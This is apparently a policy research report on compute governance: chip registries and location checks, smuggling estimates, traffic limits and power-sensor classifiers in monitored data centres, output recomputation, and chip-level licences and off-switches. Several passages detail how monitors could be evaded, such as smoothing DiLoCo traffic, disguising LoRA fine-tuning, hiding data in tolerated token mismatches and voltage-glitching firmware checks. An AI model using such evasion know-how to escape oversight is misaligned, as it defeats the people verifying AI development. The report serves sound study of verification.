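The counts were made to estimate who owns the chips, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains. They mostly start from chipmakers' reported revenue and then divide the chips among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and news reports. They do not cover which country the chips are in or what they are used for, and rented compute appears under the cloud provider that owns it. The "other" category includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, national AI projects and research laboratories that operate openly, which makes it less suspicious than it might sound.

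A margin of a million H100-equivalents is also within the range of ordinary error. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI found in April 2026 that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category. The correction removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, as much as Koopmanschap and Barten treat as unaccounted for.

Locating the chips is harder than attributing them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing 15% of the world's AI compute. This figure seems to come from the launch of Epoch's data-centre database, which then tracked 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. By September 2026, Epoch's *AI data centers* page gave coverage of 44% across 86 sites, and by December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. So a small research group using mostly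 public information has located perhaps half of the world's AI compute by concentrating on the biggest sites. Epoch says that many data centres under 100 MW are missing.

Epoch AI's ownership counts include only data-centre chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, not gaming cards or desktop computers. Koopmanschap and Barten also exclude consumer hardware, and leave open whether it could be used to violate an agreement. Omitting this hardware may be reasonable for now if an agreement limits only the largest training runs. But it is a serious omission for rules on how people use published models, because many of those models can run on a gaming card.

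### How well paper trails have worked

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which has unintentionally tested, on a large scale, how well paper trails can track chips. Smugglers have had strong reasons to evade the rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, which would be about a third of all the AI compute in China.

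The range is wide largely because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been discovered. Epoch assumed between 10% and 80%. Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for about 90% of that. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Reporters found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. These are allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

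The Megaspeed case shows that records can reveal, without satellite pictures, a discrepancy between what a company has imported and what is in its buildings. Customs data can reveal similar gaps between countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers this mismatch consistent with roughly $3 billion of smuggling.

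Smaller shipments are sometimes discovered. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports that in June 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport opened a consignment of "computer parts" and found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips. If each server drew 10 kilowatts, the whole shipment would have needed less than a megawatt, too little for a satellite to spot the servers once installed. Epoch's list of cases even includes a student with six chips. But journalists have found dozens of Chinese dealers offering restricted chips, and one dealer said that companies typically ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

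Koopmanschap and Barten have in mind a system in which a verifier would follow every chip from the factory. Export controls are weaker than that, so the smuggling does not refute their view that new chips can be controlled. But it suggests that control would have to start at the factory, because many chips are smuggled past controls that rely on records kept by buyers and shippers.

### Dispersed sites and the proposed countermeasures

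Hidden sites can be used together. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found that dispersed sites, each too small to need registering under current proposals, could together carry out large training runs. This is a forecast from a simulation based on much smaller published experiments. Rahman is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted a treaty requiring the registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

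Rahman's main amendment is to limit memory as well as speed. A limit on speed alone would miss clusters with unusually large memories, which can hold larger models than the drafters intended. Registration would also apply to any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that this would force someone training a frontier model in secret to use five times as many sites and spend nearly twice as much. Rahman's later paper estimates a cost increase of about 50%, for a somewhat smaller model.

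Rahman designed the memory limit with training in mind, but it would also affect inference. Two servers with eight H200s each are enough to run Kimi K3 as published. Together they have exactly the speed of 16 H100s, so a rule that applies only above that speed would not cover them, but their memory is well over the new limit. A single such server is under both limits and would remain unregistered, though it can hold a compressed version of K3. The limit also does not count the kinds of memory used in gaming cards and desktop computers. Rahman sees the exclusion of workstations and single servers as an advantage because it keeps the burden on ordinary users low.

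The other countermeasures rely on the size of a secret training operation. Buying thousands of chips leaves financial records, even if the buyer splits the order into small purchases, and banks already look for people who split up cash deposits to avoid reporting rules. Running many sites takes many technicians, any of whom could report the project for a reward. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would reward informants who expose illegal chip exports, and Rahman proposes the same for illegal training. Short-notice inspections could also help, since evidence at one site may lead inspectors to the others.

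Rahman rates rewards for informants as highly effective against private organisations but weak against states, whose employees are harder to reach and protect. The memory limit and inspections have a medium rating against both. A chip registry with location checks has the best ratings overall, high against private organisations and medium against states. Rahman rejects capping internet speeds and monitoring internet traffic as too burdensome or too easy to evade.

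Someone who fine-tunes and runs one model on one server makes one purchase, has no employees and uses one site, so financial records and informants are much less likely to expose that person than to expose a secret network. The registry is the only one of Rahman's countermeasures that would be about as informative for eight chips as for 8,000.

### Tracking chips from the factory

A chip registry gives each chip an identifier at the factory, then records who has it, every transfer, and when it is scrapped. Inspectors can later compare chips' identifiers with the registry. Because each record is tied to a chip and not a building, it applies whether the chip is in a warehouse full of cooling equipment or an office above a shop.

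Location checks would make the registry harder to cheat. In the version Rahman describes, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have produced. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets a maximum distance. A reply within one millisecond means the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. This can show that a chip has moved to another country, but not which room it is in. It would also be a warning sign if many chips stopped replying.

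Congress is considering a limited version, the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check the location of advanced AI chips sold abroad. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster says the representatives put nothing in writing.

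The bill is meant to stop smuggling, so it would not create a general registry. The committee version quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) applies to chips exported to or moved within foreign countries, not to those that stay in the United States. It gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement and allows periodic audits instead of location signals. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that a company expecting an audit could move incriminating hardware beforehand. The objection seems right for any inspection scheme that gives notice.

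### Whether undetectable sites are ungovernable

Koopmanschap and Barten show that a verifier is unlikely to find a facility below 10 MW by searching for it. Their result does not prove that AI use in such facilities is impossible to govern, because a verifier doesn't need to search for an office server if a registry already lists its chips. They also point out that once the regime covers all new chips, a verifier has to look for hidden capacity only among chips made before the agreement began.

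Those existing chips are a big exception because many lack the firmware needed for location checks, and Rahman expects the gap to last as long as they remain usable. But their share of the world's compute will fall quickly. Epoch AI reports that Google's AI chips shipped through Broadcom in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of 2 million H100s, a tenth of the stock Koopmanschap and Barten counted. That decline helps a lot with limiting frontier training, because old chips will soon make up too little of the world's compute to train competitive models.

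Accounting for chips helps much less with small-scale use. If a verifier accounts for 99% of the stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1% is about 200,000, enough for 25,000 office servers. Those chips threaten a limit on training mainly if someone combines thousands of them, physically or over a network, but any one of the servers could by itself break a rule against running certain models. The chips don't have to be recent either, as Puri's estimates for a data-centre chip from 2017 showed.

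Consumer chips are a larger exception, and one that will not shrink over time. Tracking gaming cards from the factory is technically possible, since they also come from a limited number of manufacturers. But the registry would have to cover millions of ordinary purchases, resales and home computers, and it would be hard to keep accurate even if the public accepted the intrusion.

The office server is therefore easier to govern than its size suggests, provided its chips are new enough to be on the register. A verifier could learn from the register who owns the server and roughly where it is, without noticing the building. The register would not show which model the server was running or whether its owner had fine-tuned that model for a forbidden purpose.

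## Telling training, fine-tuning and inference apart in a monitored data centre

In a declared data centre, a verifier can attach instruments to the chips, their power supply and the cables between them. In small tests, these instruments distinguish ordinary training from inference quite reliably. Fine-tuning is harder to classify because some forms produce little more traffic than inference does, and an operator can hide a small job among permitted ones.

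### Why large training runs produce so much traffic

A large model usually occupies all the chips in one machine or rack, called a node. A data centre runs many nodes, each with its own copy of the model. During inference the copies work independently. Each answer depends only on the user's prompt, so a node receives text and sends text back. In training, each copy processes different data and calculates its own gradients. The nodes then have to combine these gradients before updating the weights, or the copies would no longer match. There is one gradient value per weight, so at each training step the nodes exchange a set of numbers as large as the model.

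Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. They assume that each gradient value takes 2 bytes, that a node both sends and receives the full set, and that a training step lasts about 10 seconds:

(671 × 10^9) × 2 bytes × 2 ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second

For inference, they take a node of 72 chips, each processing 10,000 tokens a second, with 2 bytes per token:

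72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second

These figures round to 10^11 and 10^6, a ratio of 100,000. The length of a step is a rough guess, but even if it were wrong by a factor of a hundred, training would still need at least a thousand times as much traffic as inference.

### Limits on the links between chips

A verifier could exploit this difference by making the links between nodes too slow for sending gradients but fast enough for sending text. Kulp and colleagues proposed this idea in a 2024 RAND paper on export controls and called it a "fixed set". Chips within a small set communicate at full speed, but the set is hard to connect to others. Scher and Thiergart worked out tentative speed limits that would block training and allow inference.

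Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small version of a monitored data centre in 2026. They rented two machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips (an older model than the H100), and joined them with a single network cable. Monitoring software on each machine recorded the traffic. For training, they fine-tuned all the weights of two language models, the larger of which had 8 billion parameters. For inference, they generated text, images and short videos. They also tried to evade the monitor with DiLoCo, a method in which each machine trains alone for many steps (500 in this case) before the machines combine their results.

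| Workload | Traffic between the two machines |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 2–3 GB per second on average |
| The same with DiLoCo | Almost none, then bursts of 150–200 MB per second |
| Generating text | About 10 KB per second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 KB per second |
| Loading a model before inference | A brief burst above 1 MB per second |

The chosen limit was 1 MB per second, with an additional alarm if more than 2 GB crossed the link in an hour. All the inference stayed under the limit once the model had loaded, and both kinds of training exceeded it. Loading could be a permitted exception. For example, a server trusted by the verifier could check that the weights are allowed before passing them on.

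The DiLoCo run was detected because it sent data in bursts, but an operator could spread the same data out evenly. The run sent about 100 GB in total, which would take about 50 hours at just under 2 GB an hour and would set off neither alarm. Ordinary training sends more than 10 TB, which would take more than 100 days at 1 MB per second. The limit therefore makes ordinary training across machines impractical, but may delay a small DiLoCo run by only a couple of days. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test this kind of evasion. They mention newer variants of DiLoCo that may need even less traffic.

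They also acknowledge other weaknesses. The monitoring software runs on the operator's machines, so the operator could easily falsify its reports. It takes a reading only every 15 seconds, so it can miss short bursts of activity, and it does not cover every channel. Four chips are also too few to represent a commercial cluster, where inference may involve dozens of chips per model and much of the work is experiments that fit neither category. They still consider the approach promising and call for more realistic trials.

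Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a data centre divided into "pods", each just large enough to run the biggest permitted model. One example of a pod is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips with 13.5 TB of fast memory. Each pod's external link carries at most 125 MB per second, and a router assigns incoming requests to pods at random, so that pods cannot easily pass data to one another. Lucid, which is developing such a system, estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as much chip time as without the restrictions. One reason is that no pod could hold such a model during training.

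Nobody has built or attacked this design yet, and an AI research tool produced the estimate. The estimate also depends on details of the installation. If the operator could choose which pods share a router, Lucid's own figure for the penalty falls to as low as 25. The proposal covers only the training of models larger than those already in use, and explicitly excludes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning inside one pod.

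### How fine-tuning gets past the limits

The simplest way for an operator to get round a limit on links between machines is to use only one machine. In the 2026 experiment, fine-tuning all the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model needed about 128 GB at the usual 16 bytes per parameter, plus some working memory. Each machine had 160 GB, so an operator could have done the job on one of them, more slowly, without sending anything to the other.

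Larger permitted groups leave more room for fine-tuning. By the same rule, the 13.5 TB in one of Lucid's pods is enough to fine-tune all the weights of a model with about 840 billion parameters, so GLM-5.3, with 753 billion, would just fit. With LoRA, the pod could also adapt Kimi K3, whose weights take up only 1.56 TB. A group large enough to run a model efficiently is nearly always large enough to adapt it with LoRA.

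LoRA also needs much less traffic when it runs across several nodes, because only the small added matrices have gradients. For a 70-billion-parameter model, these gradients come to about half a gigabyte per step, compared with 140 GB for all the weights. Sending them at 1 MB per second takes about eight minutes, which is slow for a run of a thousand steps, but an operator could combine LoRA with DiLoCo and exchange updates far less often.

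Reinforcement learning gets round the limit in a different way, because much of it is inference and the output is text. The small run described earlier produced 3.2 billion tokens, or 6.4 GB at 2 bytes per token, which could cross a 1 MB per second link in under two hours. An operator could generate the model's attempts on monitored chips, calculate the weight changes on a few hidden ones, and send the changes back as a LoRA file.

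Researchers have measured only some of these cases:

| Activity | Traffic across the limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights across two machines | Thousands of times the limit | Measured |
| The same with DiLoCo | Large bursts, small total | Measured, but without smoothing out the bursts |
| LoRA across several nodes | Hundreds of times less than full fine-tuning | Calculated, not tested |
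| Reinforcement learning with hidden chips | Mostly text | Argued, not tested |
| Any run inside one permitted group | None needed | Follows from the design |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that the mechanism may not work against LoRA and reinforcement learning, which they leave to future work. They add that a limit on traffic cannot distinguish inference on one model from inference on another. The first test case, a modified open model in a declared data centre, would therefore pass during both fine-tuning and inference. The person could fine-tune the model on a few chips in one machine and then run it with no more traffic than any other user.

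### Reading power use and chip activity

Instruments on individual chips can detect training that is confined to one machine. Inference only runs the model forwards, while training adds a backward pass and then an update to the weights. These phases load the chip differently, so they produce a pattern in its power use.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for the pattern in nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop card to data-centre models, and trained a classifier to pick out the training runs. It was right 98.2% of the time. They then spent five rounds devising disguises for training and improving the classifier to catch them. In the last round, the evader could study the previous classifier's inner workings. The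 improved classifier detected between 43% and 87% of the training hidden by new disguises of this kind. Disguised LoRA was the only type of training it missed more than half the time.

The operator's own software collects these readings, so an operator who owns the chips could invent them. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the chips have tamper-resistant reporting. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores what a verifier can learn from how quickly a chip does certain work, when the verifier trusts neither the chip nor the computer it sits in. Delays can indicate that something else is using the chip, but the evidence is only statistical and does not identify a model.

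Another solution is to measure a chip's power use from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor round the power cable of one H200. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using five-second recordings of seventeen open models and various other programs. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power as the chip updated the weights.

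LoRA was again the hardest to detect, because it changes so few weights that the dip is short and an operator can put long stretches of real inference between updates. The classifier detected this disguise 48–88% of the time when it was not in the training data. Adding a rule that checks for the dip raised detection to at least 98%. The four disguises cut training speed by 28–69%, which would be a serious loss for a frontier developer but hardly matters for a small job. Even with a 69% slowdown, the $125 fine-tuning job described earlier would cost about $400.

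Both classifiers need examples of forbidden work to learn from. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tests a monitor that learns from declared work, using one H200. The operator declares what the chip will do, the verifier records the chip's supply current during that work, and the monitor then flags any current that looks different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Over a day of recordings, it also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

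The monitor's weak point is the original recording, the 340 windows of declared work used to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added just 18 windows of training to them, the monitor missed every window of the best-hidden run. It still raised no alarm on permitted work, so it appeared to be working. An inspector would have to supervise the recording and later test the monitor with training runs disguised in similar ways. The experiment used one small model with 168 million parameters, and did not include the diluted LoRA that was hardest for the other two classifiers to identify.

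All three studies count fine-tuning as training, so instruments on each chip could cover the jobs that limits on links miss. How useful an alarm is depends on the data centre's rules. If only inference on a few declared models is allowed, any sign of training is suspicious. But a commercial cloud may have thousands of customers who fine-tune models legally, and correctly detecting training there would not show whether someone is adapting a model for customer service or for fraud. Power readings also help little once the modified model is running, because a chip does the same multiplications with the new weights as with the old ones.

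Putting sensors on every chip in a large facility would be expensive, but a single meter on the building's power supply gives much less detail. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of a large training run, in which thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange gradients, about once a second. In simulated data, their method detected at least 96% of training runs that made no attempt to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they found, varying the amount of work in each step, evaded detection in 13% of day-long runs. In small-scale trials, it also made training take roughly two to four times as much compute.

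The simulation treats small fine-tuning jobs as part of the normal background. Four of them together make up about 5% of the AI computing load, whether or not a forbidden run is present. The method is meant to find a single run that dominates the data centre's load, not a job on eight chips.

Total energy use is not precise enough either. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case for an A100 chip, the figure was 116% of the chip's declared capacity. It can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a less precise number format that runs faster. If the verifier could re-run the declared work and had other information about the chip's settings, the figure fell to 5.9%. In a data centre of 10,000 chips, even 5.9% would leave room for hidden work equal to the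 output of 590 chips. The 29-hour fine-tuning job on one H100 is about 0.01% of what such a data centre does in a day.

### Recording traffic and recomputing outputs

A verifier can check which model is running by testing the model's outputs. A network tap keeps a trustworthy record of what goes into and out of the data centre, and a separate computer repeats a sample of the work to see whether the declared model produces those outputs.

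*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives the most detailed design for the tap. A device on the data centre's external connection computes hashes of all the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of the data changes. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. If the verifier later asks about a particular exchange, the operator has to produce data that matches the hash, and a secure facility examines it without revealing it to the verifier. The operator can check that the device leaks nothing else by monitoring its output through an optical splitter, which copies the light in a fibre without any electronics.

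The device also removes places where an operator could hide messages, such as the exact timing of packets and unused fields in their headers. It is meant to make it hard to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but it does not directly prevent the work itself.

Repeating the work may not reproduce the original output, because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. The order depends on the chip and on how many other requests it is handling. A tiny difference may change one token, and then everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests to one model, with all deliberate randomness turned off, produced 80 different outputs.

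The method compares answers token by token, so the whole answer does not need to match. A model gives each possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. If the operator and the verifier use the same starting number, or seed, for the noise, they should nearly always pick the same token. The verifier runs the operator's finished answer through its own copy of the model and, at every position, compares the operator's token with the one it would have chosen. When the operator is honest, more than 98% of the tokens match exactly. Where they differ, the verifier measures how far the operator's token fell below the highest score after noise was added, and averages this gap over many tokens.

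In tests on three open models, this method detected a secret switch to 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Smaller changes took thousands of tokens to detect. Detection was weaker when the operator and the verifier used different types of chip. For one mixture-of-experts model, the difference between an A100 and an H200 masked a slight change in how randomly the model chose its words. Karvonen and colleagues tested simulated bugs and changes to precision, settings and seeds, but not fine-tuned models. A model whose fine-tuning affects only certain topics would presumably match the original on most other prompts, so the verifier would have to sample conversations where the two differ.

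Other methods compare numbers from inside the model. *TOPLOC* (2025) records a compact summary of these numbers and reports identifying a changed model, prompt or precision with 100% accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues dispute the result for precision because they found that TOPLOC's single fixed threshold missed changes as small as quantisation. They also note that such summaries show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. Checks that use only the text do worse, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that they struggle to expose a substituted model. It also concludes that checking the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens works well if the auditor has a copy of the correct model.

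Operators could also remove most of the variation at its source. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, have recently added a mode that gives identical results every time. The paper instead proposes generating text at normal speed, then checking it and redoing any part that does not match. If the operator and the verifier used the same chips and software, the verifier could then require an exact match. This is harder to arrange across an industry that uses many kinds of chip.

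The chance of catching a substituted model depends on how many outputs it produces. Suppose the verifier recomputes a random share s of all outputs, and that every check on a false output succeeds. If the operator produces k outputs with the substituted model, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^k

If the verifier checks one output in 1,000, someone who generates 3,000 outputs has a 95% chance of being caught, but someone who generates 100 has less than a 10% chance. To reach 95% for 100 outputs, the verifier would have to check about 3% of everything the data centre produces. This may be practical, since Karvonen and colleagues note that a model can often check text three to five times as fast as it can generate it. But more checks also produce more false alarms. At the 1% false-alarm rate they use to score their method, 1,000 checks a day on honest outputs would produce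 about ten false alarms.

Sampling therefore works well for checking large services and long-running agents, but poorly for checking a person who needs only a few dozen answers. It also checks only whether the declaration is true. If a cloud customer declares a modified model and provides its weights, the outputs will match, and the verifier still has to decide whether that model is allowed.

### How quickly data centres could install these measures

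These methods attract interest partly because people hope governments could use them at short notice, without waiting for a new generation of chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that engineers could install simple software monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks. Lucid Computing calls its design "rapidly deployable today" because it uses ordinary network equipment and does not require the verifier to see models or users' data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

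These estimates cover different amounts of work. An operator can easily falsify the two-week version. Lucid's would also need cameras, tamper-resistant enclosures and inspections to ensure that nobody had added a hidden cable or wireless link. A demonstration device would need much more development before two rival states would trust it in a facility with 100,000 chips. Baker and colleagues expect such methods to stay open to evasion for now. They agree that network taps and sensors could be added to existing chips, but say the strongest taps need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

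Sceptics also doubt that quickly installed measures would slow AI development much even if they worked as designed, because a developer could combine monitored inference with hidden training. A developer that had secretly kept 5% of its chips could generate attempts for reinforcement learning on the monitored 95% and calculate the weight changes on the hidden chips. Recomputing outputs makes this harder, because the model under development is not the declared one. But if the verifier tolerates mismatches in 1% of tokens as rounding noise, the developer might hide data in those tokens. On a link of 1 MB per second, that would be 10 KB per second, so the 6.4 GB of text from the small reinforcement-learning run would take about a week to send. Sending weights in is easier, since the *Fingerprinting* design places no limit on data hidden in users' prompts.

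Three additions might close this route. The verifier could demand evidence that the declared work uses nearly all of the chips' capacity, which would leave little for hidden work. It could have the chips' memory erased every few minutes, before a new version of a model could arrive over a slow link. Or it could make recomputation so exact that almost no hidden data would fit. The third is closest to existing practice, because vLLM and SGLang now have repeatable modes. Wiping one rack's memory in a way that a verifier could confirm took about 24 hours in an early test by Amodo Design, which hosts the H200 used in the current-sensor studies.

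The two sides are partly answering different questions. Lucid's estimate is about training a new model, much larger than any in use, from scratch, and even a leaky limit makes that much harder. The sceptics are concerned with improving existing models, which requires moving much less data. Their case looks stronger on that question, though it rests on calculations rather than a working demonstration.

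A quick installation would also disrupt legitimate users. Under Lucid's design, each pod runs only inference, so customers could no longer fine-tune models there, install their own software or let an agent run its tools on the same machine. A cloud provider would have to move that work to other hardware, which would need a different kind of monitoring.

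## Licences and limits built into chips

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in or attached to a chip that reports on or limits what the chip does. A function inside the chip would go wherever the chip goes, even to an office, whereas a current sensor or a network tap covers only the data centre where someone has installed it. Some plans for halting AI development depend on these mechanisms. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that relies partly on chips that stop after a set number of operations. They concede that some of their mechanisms, particularly those that need hardware changes, are not ready for use.

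### Reporting, metering, limiting and switching off

Proposals often combine four functions that do different jobs:

- A chip can report facts about itself, such as its identity or the software it has loaded. If it signs the report with a secret key, so that someone elsewhere can check it, engineers call this remote attestation.
- It can meter its work by counting operations, clock cycles or energy.
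- It can limit one capability, such as the speed of its links to other chips.
- It can switch itself off unless it has permission to run.

An offline licence is a cryptographic permit that lets a chip do a set amount of work without a network connection before it needs another permit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides an offline licensing system into the licence, a meter that tracks how much of the licence the chip has used, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out.

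The meter could, for example, track how often the arithmetic units are used, which gives a rough count of matrix multiplications, the main operation in neural networks. It could also track traffic between chips, since heavy traffic suggests that they are sharing a job. H100s already have counters for operations, memory accesses, traffic and power, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). These counters don't show what the computation is for.

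### An offline licence in firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes a version that a manufacturer could send to existing chips as an update to their firmware, the low-level software that runs a device. Each licence is a small file that names one chip, has a serial number and states an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. A regulator signs the file with a private key, and a matching public key in the firmware lets the chip check the signature. The system then works as follows:

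1. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware. It then looks for a licence that names this chip, has a valid signature, and has a higher serial number than any licence it has used before.
2. If there is no such licence, the chip asks for one and refuses to compute.
3. If there is one, the chip records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to its meter.
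4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

Owners could request licences by e-mail or through a website and load them by hand, so the system also works for chips with no internet connection. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time. The design does not have to distinguish between kinds of work, which makes it simpler than Nvidia's 2021 limiter on cryptocurrency mining. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six months. Governments could compel owners of older chips to install the update, or manufacturers could make it a condition of keeping the warranty.

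Public documents suggest that the H100 has the security features this design needs, but there are several ways round the design. If the manufacturer releases flawed firmware, any chip whose owner doesn't install the fix stays vulnerable. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an attack in which a precisely timed change in voltage makes a chip accept unsigned firmware. Owners could also stockpile licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. The chip's tamper-resistant memory may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits for recording old licences, which limits how often licences can be replaced. If a chip could record 100 of them over five years of continuous use, each would have to last about 18 days.

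### What a count of cycles can restrain

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.8 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last about six days. Different jobs would use very different numbers of these licences:

| Job | Time on H100s | Licences used |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10^25 FLOP | 29 days on 10,000 chips | About 45,000 |
| Small reinforcement-learning run, 70-billion-parameter model | 52 days on one chip | About 8 |
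| Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens | 29 hours on one chip | 0.2 |
| Writing 100,000 short posts with it, one at a time | 15 hours on one chip | 0.1 |

A regulator that receives requests for 45,000 licences from one company knows that a large computation is under way, and can stop it by withholding the remaining licences. To stop the fine-tuning job the same way, the regulator would have to limit the chip to less than 29 hours of work, which would also block most legitimate uses.

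The type of throttle also affects how much a licence limits small jobs. Ansari describes a 2024 RAND proposal by Kulp and colleagues in which an unlicensed chip keeps running at 1% of its computing performance. That would stretch the 29-day training run to nearly eight years, but an office server with eight chips could still finish the 29-hour fine-tuning job in about 15 days. Text generation might slow down even less, because memory speed normally limits it more than arithmetic does. One H100 could still produce up to 28 tokens a second from a 70-billion-parameter model if the throttle slowed only arithmetic, but less than one token a second if it slowed memory as well. Petrie's design avoids the problem by stopping the chip completely.

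Offline licences are better suited to controlling who can use a chip. A stolen or smuggled chip stops working when its licence runs out, and if inspectors find chips missing, the regulator can refuse to renew their licences. Refusing renewal could stop even a single office server, if the regulator had reason to suspect its owner. But someone with a clean record who fine-tunes an open model for fraud would still get licences.

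### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

The firmware design gives an attacker a single check to defeat. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of separate checks into the chip itself. Each "security block" is a tiny circuit that controls an essential part of the chip, such as some of its addition logic or a switch that routes data.

Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the authorising body. If that body approves, it signs a licence valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into the circuit, then raises its allowance. The allowance falls with each operation, and when it reaches zero the block stops doing its part of the chip's work. The chip has to be off by default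 because a stop signal can't reliably reach a chip that its owner has shielded and disconnected.

Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures. It needs about 9,000 logic gates of four transistors each, and Petrie puts the whole block at under 40,000 transistors. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share is

(10,000 × 40,000) ÷ (80 × 10^9) = 0.005, or 0.5%

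Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight limit, because experience with payment cards suggests that protecting such circuits against voltage attacks and electronic eavesdropping takes extra space. But even if the blocks were three times as big, they would take up only 1.5% of the chip.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic they control. Petrie mainly aims to prevent the unauthorised use of at least 10,000 chips, and much of the protection comes from the difficulty of repeating such delicate work on every chip. Someone unlocking one office server would have to do it on only eight chips, although even that would take expensive equipment and rare skills.

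### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

The flexHEG design proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) would seal an AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor, called a "guarantee processor". This processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and could inspect the data and instructions passing in either direction. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys. It could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

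The guarantee processor issues a signed receipt for each piece of work, recording what data went in and how the chip processed it. If three chips contribute X, Y and Z operations to training one model, their guarantee processors can combine the receipts to show that the model took X + Y + Z operations. They can then give the verifier only a statement that the total was below a legal limit. Receipts that account for a data centre's entire capacity can also prove that its chips did not do something, such as contribute to a forbidden training run.

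Receipts provide evidence but do not prevent forbidden work. To prevent it, the chip's owner or a group of governments would load rules into the guarantee processor, which would block any work that broke them. The processor could also require an update about every three months and stop the chip if the owner failed to install it.

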